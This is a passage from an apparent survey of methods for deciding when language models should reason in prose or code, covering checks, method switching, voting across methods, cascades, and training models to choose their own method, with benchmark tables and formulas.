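Switching methods also helped more than trying the same one again. A version that could only write another program after a failed check scored 78.39% on GSM8K, compared with 82.71% for XoT. The gap probably overstates the benefit of switching, because the repeated programs were not sampled and so varied little.

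The model can also review its solution line by line and try the same method once more before the check. In one experiment, this raised XoT's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.7% to 84.5%, but it did not improve the accuracy of programs used alone.

The active check is far from reliable, as its error rates on GSM8K show:

| Solution | Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
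| Program | Passive only | 89.5% | 0% |
| Program | Passive and active | 41.0% | 16.5% |
| Equations | Passive only | 32.7% | 0% |
| Equations | Passive and active | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The paper's text pairs these numbers differently from its table, but the table's pairing fits the share of solutions that failed to run. The passive check caught so many more wrong answers with equations because 24.2% of the equation solutions failed to run.

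Adding the active check made the verdicts less accurate overall. The share of correct verdicts fell from 79.3% to 77.9% for programs and from 88.3% to 81.2% for equations. Yet XoT's own accuracy rose from 80.4% to 82.7%, because passing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. A wrong answer that passes is final, but after rejecting a right answer XoT makes another attempt, which may well be right too.

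### When switching does harm

The trade-off can be written as a formula. Let p be the accuracy of the first method, c the share of its wrong answers that the check catches, and g the share of its right answers that the check rejects. Let r₀ be the accuracy of the next method on questions that the first got wrong, and r₁ its accuracy on questions that the first got right. If the check's verdict reveals nothing more about how hard a question is, switching changes accuracy by

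(1 − p) · c · r₀ − p · g · (1 − r₁).

For programs on GSM8K, p is 77.2%, c is 59.0% and g is 16.5%. In Zhao and colleagues' results with ChatGPT, prose was right on about 49% of the questions that programs got wrong and 89% of those they got right. If we use these as rough values for prose as the next method, switching should gain 6.6 points and lose 1.4, for an accuracy of 82.4%. Liu and colleagues measured 81.8% when they tried programs first and then prose.

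The same order lowered accuracy on GSM-Hard, from 61.8% with programs alone to 59.6%. Prose answers often get calculations with large numbers wrong, so when the check rejects a correct program, the prose answer that replaces it is likely to be wrong. Switching from equations to programs, without using prose, scored 64.6%, the best result of any order. XoT also scored 0.4 points below programs alone on SingleEQ, where the questions are very easy. Programs were wrong on only 1.9% of them, so the check had few errors to catch and many right answers it could wrongly reject.

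Weaker models gained less. Liu and colleagues ran XoT with Llama 2 models on GSM8K, GSM-Hard, Algebra and SVAMP. The 13-billion-parameter model averaged 31.0% with XoT and 31.4% with programs alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that small models are poor at active verification, and that their accuracy varies too much from one method to another. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 9.5 points over prose alone, but most of that came from using a suitable method for each test set. Compared with the best single method for each set, it gained less than half a point, and on GSM8K it lost 1.2 points.

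On FOLIO, where XoT translated questions into logic instead of writing programs, it scored 62.75% with gpt-3.5-turbo. It answered eight more of the 204 questions correctly than chain-of-thought did, while a perfect choice of method for each question would have added 38.

### Checks that guide the next attempt

XoT discards a failed solution, whereas CodeSteer, in which a small trained model guides GPT-4o, uses the failure to decide what to try next. Chen and colleagues gave the small model two sources of evidence. GPT-4o writes and runs code to test its own answer, and a fixed script estimates how complex the solution's code is by checking for features such as loops and searches. A low complexity score may mean that the program only prints an answer GPT-4o has guessed. The small model can then prompt GPT-4o for a better program, switch it to prose, or accept the answer.

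These checks account for much of the system's success. Without the answer test, its average normalised score on 37 tasks fell from 86.4 to 75.0, and without the script it fell to 77.3. Both scores are below the 77.9 of the router that chose once between code and prose, so several rounds of advice beat a single choice only when the small model had both checks.

Code can easily verify the answers to many of these tasks. On GSM-Hard and the two MATH topics in the test, CodeSteer averaged 81.7%, the same as always using code. Checking the answer to a word problem requires the model to understand the problem, so the check may repeat the solution's mistake.

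### Exact checks

For some puzzles, a simulator can check every answer without error. In *REPOT*, Mazaheri (2026) asked models to write programs that print a list of moves for puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. A simulator then played the moves and stopped at the first illegal one. In the formula, c is 100% and g is 0, so another attempt can only help.

Even repeating the same method helped under these conditions. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved with prose, with one program, with a second program after a failure, and with a repair. In a repair, the model sees where the valid moves led and continues from there.

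| Model | Prose | One program | Second program | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning | 11.6 | 86.3 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning | 83.0 | 81.3 | 84.1 | 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1 | 83.1 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17.9 | 58.7 | 68.0 | 61.4 |

With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4-mini solved three quarters of its failed puzzles on the second attempt. The other models solved between 15% and 26% of theirs. Repairing the old solution was clearly better than starting again for Gemini and clearly worse for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. Mazaheri's explanation is that repair works best when the first plan was valid for many moves before it failed, because a plan that goes wrong almost at once leaves little to reuse.

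Mazaheri did not test switching from programs to prose. For three of the four models, prose was so much weaker that another program looks like the better second attempt. Gemini solved slightly more puzzles in prose than with one program, so switching might help Gemini if the two methods fail on different puzzles.

### Switching only when the model is unsure

For ordinary logic questions, which no simulator can check, a theorem prover can check individual steps. Canoğlu and Qara have the model write its proof as a list of claims, each with the premises or earlier claims that support it, and then answer true, false or uncertain. The system translates each step separately, and the prover Prover9 tries to derive the claim from its stated support. The system drops any step that fails but can still use the others. In Logic-LM, by contrast, one bad formula can stop the whole solution.

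If the model answers true or false, the system keeps that answer, whatever the prover found. If the answer is uncertain, the prover tries to derive the conclusion, and then its opposite, from the premises and the proved claims. A successful proof replaces the model's answer. The method targets a common failure in which a model derives useful facts but stops before reaching the conclusion.

Averaged over the five recent models, this raised accuracy from 82.4% to 88.4% on FOLIO and from 65.0% to 78.8% on ProverQA. Logic-LM scored 83.1% and 73.9% respectively. Over four test sets, the prover corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct ones wrong. It could make a correct answer wrong only when that answer was "uncertain", which helps to explain why it corrected many more than it spoiled. Because of this caution, a confident wrong answer always stands.

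The system also falls back to chain-of-thought reasoning when the model's proof is malformed and one attempt to fix it fails. This happened in only 2 of 4,085 runs. On ProofWriter, though, checking the proof step by step didn't help. It scored 96.8%, compared with 97.2% for translating the whole problem for the prover.

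## Does agreement between methods show which answer to trust?

A system can also check an answer by solving the question with a second method and comparing the results. If the two answers differ, settling the question by majority vote requires a third method or several samples from each of the two.

*MathPrompter* (Imani, Du and Shrivastava, 2023), an early system of this kind, compares formulas before it compares answers. It replaces the numbers in a question with letters, so the shop in the earlier example receives A crates of B bottles and finds C broken. A language model then writes an algebraic expression, here A × B − C, and separately a Python function. The system evaluates both on several sets of random values and puts in the original numbers only if the results match every time. It repeats this a few times and returns the most frequent answer.

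The random values make it less likely that two different formulas agree by coincidence. Adding and multiplying give the same result for 2 and 2, but not for most other pairs of numbers. On MultiArith, *MathPrompter* scored 92.5%, compared with 78.7% for prose reasoning with the same kind of model. Part of that gain may come from calculating the answers in Python instead of leaving the arithmetic to the model.

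### What a match is worth

Suppose that a prose answer is right with probability p and a program's answer with probability q, and that the two succeed or fail independently. Both are right with probability pq, and then they match. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and then they match only if they arrive at the same wrong answer. Call the chance of that c. The probability that a matching answer is right is then

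pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)c).

With p = q = 0.8 and c = 0.1, this is 0.64/0.644, or 99.4%. With c = 0.6, it is 0.64/0.664, or 96.4%. So if two methods were each wrong a fifth of the time, their matching answers would rarely be wrong. But their answers would differ on about a third of the questions, and the system would need another way to answer those.

The chance c that two wrong answers match depends partly on the form of the answer. Two unrelated mistakes in a word problem seldom lead to the same number. On a multiple-choice question with k options, c is 1/(k − 1) if wrong answers are spread evenly, which is one third for four options and one half for FOLIO's three. If one wrong option is more tempting than the others, c is higher. On a yes-or-no question, c is 1 because there is only one wrong answer.

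*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. It tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning at length beforehand, and each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. On MATH-500, wrong answers coincided 30% to 38% of the time without reasoning and 49% to 51% with it. The rates were 10% to 14% without reasoning and 19% to 26% with it on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On GPQA-Diamond, whose questions have four options, they were 61% to 65% without reasoning and 74% to 77% with it.

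When the model reasons, its wrong answers therefore match more often, but it also gives fewer of them. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors found in single answers, whether or not the models reasoned. All of these measurements compare answers from the same method. A chain-of-thought answer and a program may be less likely to produce the same wrong answer.

### Why the methods fail together

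The formula also assumes that the two methods fail independently. We can test this with the GSM8K results of Zhao and colleagues, because the questions the oracle misses are the ones both methods get wrong. With GPT-4, prose was wrong on 5.4% of the questions and programs on 6.0%. If these errors were independent, both methods would be wrong on 0.3% of the questions, or about four out of 1,319. Both were actually wrong on 2.9%, or about 38.

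The table repeats the test for each model. The last two columns use the measured shares of questions that both methods got right and that both got wrong. They use two possible values of c because the accuracies do not show how often the wrong answers matched.

| Model | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, measured | Matching answers right if c = 0.1 | Matching answers right if c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
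| Codex | 10.1% | 18.5% | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| ChatGPT | 4.0% | 10.6% | 98.5% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.3% | 2.9% | 99.7% | 98.1% |

ChatGPT's two methods were each right about 80% of the time, nearly matching the worked example above. With c = 0.6, its matching answers would be right 96.4% of the time if the methods were independent, but the measured overlap lowers that to 91.7%. GPT-4's matching answers are still very reliable, though at the same c they would be wrong about nine times as often as they would be if its methods were independent.

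Some overlap in errors is inevitable because questions vary in difficulty. Suppose that two methods always get three quarters of the questions right and that each has a 20% chance on the rest. Both methods then score 80% overall, but both are wrong on 16% of the questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent across all questions. Even with c = 0.1, a matching answer to one of the hard questions is right only 38% of the time. The high average reliability of matching answers comes from the easy questions, where either method alone would have been right.

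Another likely cause is that both methods misread the question in the same way. An interpreter prevents arithmetic errors, but the same model interprets the question for both methods. If it misreads Mia's question as the faulty marble program did, both can return 18.67. Comparing the answers cannot reveal this mistake, and neither can testing the formulas on random values, as *MathPrompter* does, because the two formulas are equivalent. A few of GPT-4's 38 shared failures may instead come from ambiguous questions, which Zhao and colleagues found among the errors they read.

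On hard multiple-choice questions, agreement can be a poor guide. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course who drew 50 answers for each question in a run. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 40 of GPT-4.1's 50 answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.

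The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions and again found that the larger model's answers agreed with each other more but were no more accurate. In a separate comparison, step-by-step reasoning lowered the error rate of GPT-4.1-mini's high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

Using models from different companies does not make their errors independent either. In a smaller test, Ding found that two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than chance would explain. These results come from models that are no longer the strongest, and from a test where two models can easily give the same wrong answer, so the 48% is not a reliable estimate for word problems.

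### A three-way vote against switching

Liu and colleagues built XoT, a system that checks each answer and switches method if the check fails. They compared it with a vote over one prose answer, one program and one set of equations. The table shows accuracy in %, with the best single method chosen separately for each test set.

| Test set | Best single method | Three-way vote | XoT |
|---|---|---|---|
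| GSM8K | 80.2 | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| SVAMP | 79.5 | 84.7 | 83.6 |
| AQuA | 55.1 | 55.6 | 61.7 |
| Algebra | 82.3 | 79.7 | 89.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 61.8 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| AddSub | 88.4 | 89.4 | 90.5 |
| SingleOP | 93.4 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| SingleEQ | 98.1 | 97.2 | 97.7 |
| MultiArith | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| Average | 81.8 | 82.6 | 84.6 |

Most of XoT's two-point lead over the vote comes from Algebra and AQuA. Across the other seven sets, XoT leads by only 0.3 points, and the vote scores higher on SVAMP, MultiArith and, by 0.1 points, SingleOP. The vote beats the best single method on six of the nine sets, but on average it gains only 0.8 points over choosing the best method for each set.

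Equations and prose did about equally well on Algebra, and only programs did poorly. These scores, reported by Liu and colleagues, seem to conflict with their explanation of the Algebra result, which is that a vote fails when the questions suit one method exceptionally well. When the program is wrong, the vote has a clear majority for the right answer only if equations and prose both produce it, while XoT needs just one right answer that passes its checks. A version that tried equations first and prose second, without programs, scored 92.0% on Algebra.

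On AQuA, about a quarter of the programs and 30% of the equations failed to produce an answer, so the vote often had only one or two answers to count. XoT could instead try another method after each failure.

XoT was also cheaper, because it stops at the first answer that passes, while the vote runs all three methods. XoT used about 4,500 tokens per question and the vote about 5,400, with each generated token counted twice to reflect its higher price. Skipping the third method whenever the first two agree would reduce the vote's cost without changing its result.

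Zhao and colleagues object that such votes count every method equally, however good it is. One remedy is to give more weight to answers in which the model seems confident. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested seven ways of doing this on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. This experiment weighted samples from a single method, so it does not rule out a benefit from weighting prose and programs by how well each has done on similar questions.

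### Disagreement as a reason to ask a stronger model

A disagreement is easier to use when a stronger model is available to settle it. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system calls an expensive model only if the cheap model's answer looks doubtful. In *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, Yue, Zhao and colleagues (2023; a different group from the one that built MAmmoTH) used GPT-3.5-turbo as the cheap model and GPT-4, which then cost 30 times as much per generated token, as the expensive one.

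In the mixed version of the cascade, GPT-3.5 writes several prose solutions and several programs for each question. The system can then apply one of two rules. The voting rule pools all the answers and accepts the most frequent one if its share reaches a threshold. The verification rule accepts the most frequent prose answer only if it matches the most frequent program answer. If the system rejects GPT-3.5's answer, GPT-4 writes three prose solutions and the system returns their most frequent answer.

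The table gives averages over six test sets, which cover arithmetic, dates, navigation instructions and questions about cause and effect. Costs are relative to using GPT-4 with three solutions for every question.

| Method | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone, vote over prose | 82.1% | 12% |
| Cascade, one prose prompt, 90% threshold | 90.4% | 39% |
| Cascade, two prose prompts, 80% threshold | 91.8% | 43% |
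| Cascade, prose and programs, 60% threshold | 92.7% | 39% |
| Cascade, prose and programs, verification | 92.5% | 40% |
| GPT-4 alone, one prose solution | 92.6% | 74% |
| GPT-4 alone, vote over three prose solutions | 93.1% | 100% |

The mixed cascades came within about half a point of GPT-4's best prose result at 40% of its cost. A single GPT-4 solution is the fairer comparison because it was just as accurate as the cascades, which cost a little over half as much. On GSM8K, verification scored 94.7% at 40% of the cost, compared with 95.8% for three GPT-4 solutions.

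Mixing the methods helped because prose prompts tended to repeat each other's mistakes. Yue and colleagues found that when a prose answer was wrong, a second prose prompt with different examples often gave the same wrong answer, while a program more often gave a different answer. When the program's answer differed, it was right 43% of the time and wrong in a new way the other 57%. A system that has to pick one of the two answers can benefit only when the program is right, but a cascade benefits in both cases because it sends any disagreement to GPT-4.

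The threshold matters most around 50%. Raising it from 50% to 55% increased the mixed cascade's average accuracy from 88.8% to 92.4%, and its cost from 22% to 35%. This is probably because half of the samples are prose and half are programs, so when each method is consistent but the two disagree, each answer gets exactly 50% of the votes. A threshold of 50% accepts such an answer, while any higher threshold sends the question on. With samples from a single prose prompt, the same change raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

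Yue and colleagues also tried using GPT-3.5 or a small trained classifier to judge answers from their text. The best of these cascades reached 89.2% on GSM8K, compared with about 95% for cascades based on agreement. Passing GPT-3.5's two conflicting answers to GPT-4 as hints improved results slightly on questions about dates but made them much worse on GSM8K and the causal questions.

The cheap model must still be good enough that its samples agree on questions it can solve. With Llama 2 13B as the cheap model, the cascade cut the cost of the date questions by about half without losing accuracy. It worked poorly on GSM8K, where Llama answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly and its samples often disagreed.

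### Votes across prose, code and truth tables

*Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later extended voting to logic. One model answered each question three times, once in prose, once in Python-like code and once with a truth table. A truth table lists the possible combinations of true and false for the statements in a problem. The model crosses out the combinations that contradict a premise, then checks whether the conclusion holds in all that remain. It works through both the code and the table itself, without an interpreter or solver.

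The truth table addresses a specific weakness of prose. About two thirds of the prose errors on FOLIO came from overlooking one branch of an "either/or" or from reversing an "if–then" statement. Of the 13 questions that only the truth table solved, 12 involved one or both of these kinds of reasoning.

Without training, voting across methods lowered accuracy. On FOLIO, Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored 69.5% with prose, 63.6% with truth tables and 56.7% with code. A vote over all three scored 66.0%, while a vote over three prose answers scored 72.9%. As on Algebra, the two weaker methods could outvote the stronger one.

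Zheng and colleagues then trained the model on its own correct solutions in all three formats, over two or three rounds. Accuracy rose to 76.9% for prose, 73.9% for code and 70.0% for truth tables. The vote now scored 78.9%, which is 2.0 points above prose, or four questions out of 203. However, the vote also beat the best single format for the two other models they trained and on ProofWriter, with average gains of 1.6 to 2.5 points. Most of the improvement came from training. For the 9B model, the average over the two test sets rose from 65.4% to 73.2% before any voting, and the vote brought it to 74.8%.

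The vote helped most on long problems. On FOLIO questions that need five to eight steps, it scored 73.0%, about nine points above the average of the three formats. On easy questions, it was slightly worse than a single format. A system could therefore generate the extra answers only for difficult questions, if it can recognise them.

*Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) combines two different solvers and uses a trained classifier, instead of a vote, to choose between their answers. It works on ARC-AGI-2, puzzles in which a solver must infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. One solver uses symbolic rules and the other writes its rules in ordinary language. Each proposes two grids, and the classifier chooses one of the four. Unlike a majority vote, it can choose a grid that only one solver proposed. Combining the solvers this way raised accuracy from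 24.4% for the symbolic solver alone to 30.8%.

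## Can the answering model learn to choose for itself?

The answering model can be trained to choose a method itself, replacing a separate router, checker or vote. Someone still has to decide which method the model should learn to use on which questions, and the best choice may differ between models.

### Matching the format to the model

In *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) choose the training solutions by testing the model that will learn from them. Their method, TATA, teaches a model to choose between chain-of-thought and TIR, which alternates prose with executed code. It works as follows:

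1. The researchers collect correct prose solutions to the training questions of GSM8K and MATH, about 15,000 questions in all. GPT-4o rewrites each solution as TIR, keeping the reasoning but moving the calculations into Python.
2. They group the questions by meaning into 100 clusters for each of the two sets and keep the question at the centre of each cluster. These 100 anchor questions serve as a small practice exam.
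3. For each training question, they put the question and a prose solution into the prompt as the only worked example, and the model answers the anchor questions. The share it gets right is the prose score. The same test with the TIR solution gives the TIR score.
4. Every GSM8K question keeps its prose solutions and every MATH question keeps its TIR solutions. The scores decide which questions also get the other format. For the smallest model, these were the 30% of GSM8K questions whose scores most favoured TIR and the 35% of MATH questions whose scores most favoured prose.
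5. They fine-tune the model on these solutions. The instruction is the same for both formats, so the model has to learn from the question which one to use.

Fine-tuning a model separately on each solution would be impractical, so step 3 puts the solution in the prompt as a worked example. This takes less compute and influences the model's answers in a somewhat similar way. The test still requires about three million answers from each model.

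If the question about Mia's marbles were in the training set, its TIR score would measure how much a worked solution with code helps the model on 100 other questions. The scores do not show which method solves the training question itself, whereas routers trained on labels learn from which method got each question right.

### TATA against the other routers

Xu and colleagues also rebuilt two earlier routers with their own fine-tuned models. One falls back to prose when the code fails, as MAmmoTH does. The other has the base model read both solutions and pick one, using the eight worked examples from Zhao and colleagues. In another comparison, GPT-4o chose the format for each training question, and the model learned from those choices. The table shows average accuracy (%) over GSM8K, MATH, SVAMP and three other mathematics sets, with the average number of code runs per question in the last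 column.

| Base model | Prose | TIR | Fallback | Post-solution selection | GPT-4o picks the data | TATA | Code runs, TATA / TIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9 | 62.9 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 59.4 | 65.3 | 1.43 / 2.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.2 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 66.1 | 64.7 | 68.5 | 1.40 / 2.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.0 | 59.3 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 61.5 | 1.32 / 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.4 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 65.6 | 62.5 | 66.0 | 1.08 / 3.23 |
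| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67.5 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 68.8 | 65.9 | 71.7 | 1.26 / 2.68 |

(The paper prints 45.0 for Qwen2.5-3B with GPT-4o's choices, but the six scores behind that figure average 59.4.)

TATA is the most accurate method for all five models, beating the next best by 0.1 to 2.1 points and the better single method by 0.1 to 2.4 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 0.1-point lead over TIR is negligible, but the model runs code less than half as often.

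Fallback scores within 0.2 points of TIR for four of the models. In TIR, the model sees error messages and can correct its code, so there are probably few failures left for the fallback to handle.

Post-solution selection beats the better single method for only two of the five models. With Llama 3 on MATH, prose scored 46.5% and TIR 56.2%, so choosing between them at random would have scored about 51%. The selector scored 46.9%, which means it mostly chose the prose answer on questions that only TIR got right. This is a harsh test of the method, because the selector was a small base model, whereas Zhao and colleagues used Codex, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

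### How much is a choice per question?

Most of TATA's gain seems to come from distinguishing easy word problems from harder mathematics. After training, Llama 3 ran code 0.1 to 0.3 times per question on GSM8K, SVAMP and a similar set, but 2.3 to 2.6 times on MATH and on the college and olympiad problems. A fixed rule that used the prose-only model for the three easy sets and the TIR-only model for the three hard ones would average 61.1%, compared with TATA's 61.5%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the better single method on each set would average 72.0%, slightly above TATA's 71.7%. But TATA has the practical advantage that it works without being given the set each question comes from.

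An experiment with the training data supports the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues kept the rule that every GSM8K question has prose solutions and every MATH question has TIR solutions, but chose at random which questions also got the other format. Llama 3 trained on this data scored 61.0%, so using the individual anchor test scores to choose those questions added only about half a point.

Giving the model both formats for every question worked badly. Llama 3 scored 58.2%, barely more than with prose alone, and ran code less often on MATH (0.5 times per question) than on GSM8K (0.8 times). Learning both methods does not ensure that a model uses code where it helps most.

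This helps explain why training on GPT-4o's choices left all five models less accurate than prose-only training did. Xu and colleagues conclude that the data should suit the model that learns from it, and that a stronger model's general assessment of a question cannot replace a test. Their results support the second conclusion better than the first. Llama 3 scored 56.3% with GPT-4o's choices and 61.0% with the partly random ones, so most of the lost accuracy cannot come from a failure to tailor the choices to Llama's strengths. On MATH, Llama 3 scored 47.2% with GPT-4o's choices, close to its prose-only score, which suggests that it had learned to use too little code on hard problems.

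Testing the right model has a smaller effect. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters averaged 45.0% when the data was selected using its own scores, 44.6% using a larger Qwen model's scores, and 44.1% using Llama 3's. It averaged 40.3% when GPT-4o chose the data. Another model's scores worked nearly as well as its own, and both worked much better than GPT-4o's judgement.

### What happens when only correct answers earn a reward

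TATA's models learn by imitating solutions chosen for them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely, so it could learn by trial and error when code helps. However, three research groups found that the obvious reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, tends to push the model towards one method.

The likely reason is that training reinforces whatever the model already does. If the model writes code on only one question in twenty, code earns few rewards even when it works well, while prose improves with every round. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Learning Autonomous Code Integration for Math Language Models* when they trained the Qwen2.5 base model with such a reward, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. The model became more accurate but used code in fewer than 5% of its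 solutions. When they first fine-tuned it on solutions with code, reinforcement learning helped for a while, but then the gains levelled off. For more and more questions, the model used code either almost always or almost never, so training no longer compared the two methods.

Their remedy is to make the model try both. For each question x, it writes eight solutions in the ordinary way and eight after an opening that suggests Python. Let c stand for the choice of prose or code, π(c|x) for the probability that the model now makes that choice, and Q(x,c) for the share of the eight solutions that are correct. The target probability of each choice is proportional to

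exp(α · π(c|x) · Q(x,c)),

where α controls how strongly the target favours the better option. Training uses solutions sampled according to these targets. It reinforces the correct ones and also moves the model's own choice towards the target. Then the model writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats, so the targets change as the model improves.

Suppose code is right eight times out of eight and prose four out of eight, but the model currently chooses code only 10% of the time. With α = 4, the target for code is about 20%. The model moves towards the better method but does not switch at once, because the formula also takes into account how often it currently chooses each method.

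On MATH-500, this training raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 60.4% to 71.4%, and on the 2024 AIME competition from 13.2% to 22.6%. The baseline is the same model before training, working in prose, so the gains include everything it learned about mathematics as well as about choosing. In a narrower comparison, the trained model did 7% better when it could choose than when the prompt told it to use code.

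Wang and colleagues also measured how often the model picked the right method, judged by its results when explicitly prompted to use prose and to use code. It picked correctly 89.5% of the time. Several earlier models that could use both methods did so close to 50% of the time, and one of them, DeepSeekMath-Instruct-7B, was 11.5% less accurate when it chose for itself than when prompted to use code.

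### Rewards for variety and brevity

*ARM2* (Xie, Chu and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same problem by changing the reward. Its model can answer directly, reason briefly or at length in prose, write code and work out the result itself, or write code for an interpreter to run. When rewarded only for correctness, the model came to rely mainly on long prose reasoning, even for easy questions.

The comparison model uses GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. ARM2 samples eight answers and multiplies the reward for a correct one by two factors:

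(8 / F) · exp(−λ · (l − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)).

F is the number of answers in the group that use the same format, l is the answer's length, and l_min and l_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The first factor rewards rare formats and the second penalises long answers, with λ set to 0.5. For example, if a group has one correct program and seven correct prose answers, the program earns 8 if it is the shortest answer, and the longest prose answer earns about 0.7. Both factors fade during training until every correct answer earns 1, so the bonus for rarity does not permanently favour a bad format.

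ARM2 averaged 51.2% on the six test sets related to its training, compared with 51.8% for GRPO, and both averaged 57.1% on six others. ARM2 used over 70% fewer tokens than GRPO. Its shorter answers were less accurate in mathematics, where it scored 83.6% on GSM8K and 53.0% on MATH-500, against 87.5% and 56.4% for GRPO. But a vote over several of these answers matched GRPO's accuracy on GSM8K and eventually exceeded it at the same total length.

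The model also wrote code more often when it had an interpreter. If the program runs, its output is the answer, and if it fails, the system uses the answer that the model wrote itself. On MATH-500, ARM2 used code for 52.6% of the questions and got 47.7% of those right. A version trained and tested without an interpreter used code for 22.8% of the questions and got 38.6% of those right. The accuracy figures are not directly comparable because the two versions chose code for different questions, but the model evidently used code more when code was more useful.

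### Teaching the choice with human labels

In *Visual Programmability*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2025) reward the choice directly. They trained a chart-reading Qwen model to start each answer by stating whether it will use code or look at the chart and reason in prose. When it uses code, the model copies the chart's data into a table and calculates from the table. Code is useful for a bar chart with clear values but risky for a complicated scientific plot. In one failure, the model filled the table with data that were not in the chart, reasoned correctly from them, and answered 8 instead of 26.

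The better method depends on the question as well as the chart. Code can easily count the lines in a plot with a logarithmic scale, but the exact height of one line may be too hard to read off for a reliable table. Human annotators therefore labelled each pair of chart and question by whether code would preserve the information needed for the answer. The total reward is

0.8 · answer + 0.3 · choice + 0.15 · data + 0.05 · format.

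The choice term gives full marks for a correct answer with the labeled method, partial marks for a wrong answer with that method, and nothing for using the other method. The data term compares the model's table with the true data. The table below shows the results when Tang and colleagues left out one or both terms. ChartX contains clean, regular charts, and CharXiv contains charts from scientific papers.

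| Terms besides answer and format | Code use, ChartX | Code use, CharXiv | Average accuracy, four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 61.1% |
| Data | 100% | 100% | 60.9% |
| Choice | 50.4% | 0.7% | 61.4% |
| Data and choice | 76.0% | 10.1% | 62.8% |

Without the choice term, the model used one method for every question, and the data term determined which. The model can earn the data reward only by writing code, so adding this reward made it write code even for charts it could not read well enough.

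Models trained to use a single method averaged 61.2% with prose and 61.7% with code, so choosing between the methods gained 1.1 points over code alone. Using the better of these two models for each test set would have averaged 62.1%, which leaves 0.7 of the 1.1 points for choices within the sets. Choosing gained 0.6 points over code alone in a version with 32 billion parameters but lost 4.9 in one with 3 billion. Tang and colleagues suspect that the smaller model had trouble with the long prompt, under which it must first choose a method and then carry it out.

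The code in these experiments mainly organises the chart's data. In the worked examples the paper shows, the model writes the answer itself without any output from an interpreter. The results therefore concern the choice of how to reason, and exact execution did not contribute to the gain.

### From a choice per question to a choice per step

Some steps in a question can suit prose and others code, as in the TIR approach to Mia's marbles. A router that picks one method for the whole question cannot combine them. A model that may run code at any point chooses between them at each step, so a five-step solution has 2⁵, or 32, possible patterns.

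A mixed solution may succeed where pure prose and a pure program both fail, or fail where one of them succeeds. The accuracy of a perfect choice between the two pure methods (the oracle accuracy) is therefore no longer an upper limit, and each question no longer has a single right method to use as a label.

Wang and colleagues found that their model began to use code in the middle of its solutions after early training in which only the opening of a solution suggested it. Training can then continue by having the model complete half-written solutions with and without code and comparing the results. TATA selects its training data by whole questions, and Xu and colleagues suggest choosing at each step as future work.

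### Mixing code and prose without training

A model can learn to mix prose reasoning and code from examples in its prompt. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, gave four ordinary language models a Python workspace and up to ten turns per problem. In each turn, the model can write prose, run code or do both, and it gets the results before it continues. In one task, it has to write four sentences that end in given words. It drafts them in prose, checks the endings with code, finds a mistake and rewrites the sentence.

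The workspace alone was worth little. Over eight tasks, it raised average accuracy from 46.6% with prose to 48.3%, and it lowered accuracy on four of them, including the correction of typing errors. The researchers then had each model make six attempts at each of five practice problems per task. They tested the better attempts as worked examples on the other practice problems and kept the two that helped most. TATA judges its training solutions by the same principle, though it then uses them to change the model itself. With the two examples in the prompt, the average rose to 66.5%. (One of the eight tasks measures the variety of words instead of accuracy, so these averages mix two kinds of score.)

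Examples without code helped much less. DeepSeek V3 averaged 44.7% in plain prose without examples, 50.1% with two examples in prose, and 70.1% with two examples and the workspace. The models evidently needed both the interpreter and some guidance on how to use it.

Zhang and colleagues compared the four models with related reasoning models, which averaged 61.9%. The ordinary models with code did better overall and used 10% to 81% fewer tokens. But the lead depends on the tasks. The reasoning models scored 71.8% on AIME problems, compared with 48.8% for the models with code, and the two groups were level on zebra puzzles. The reasoning models had no interpreter, so the experiment does not show how much they would gain from one.

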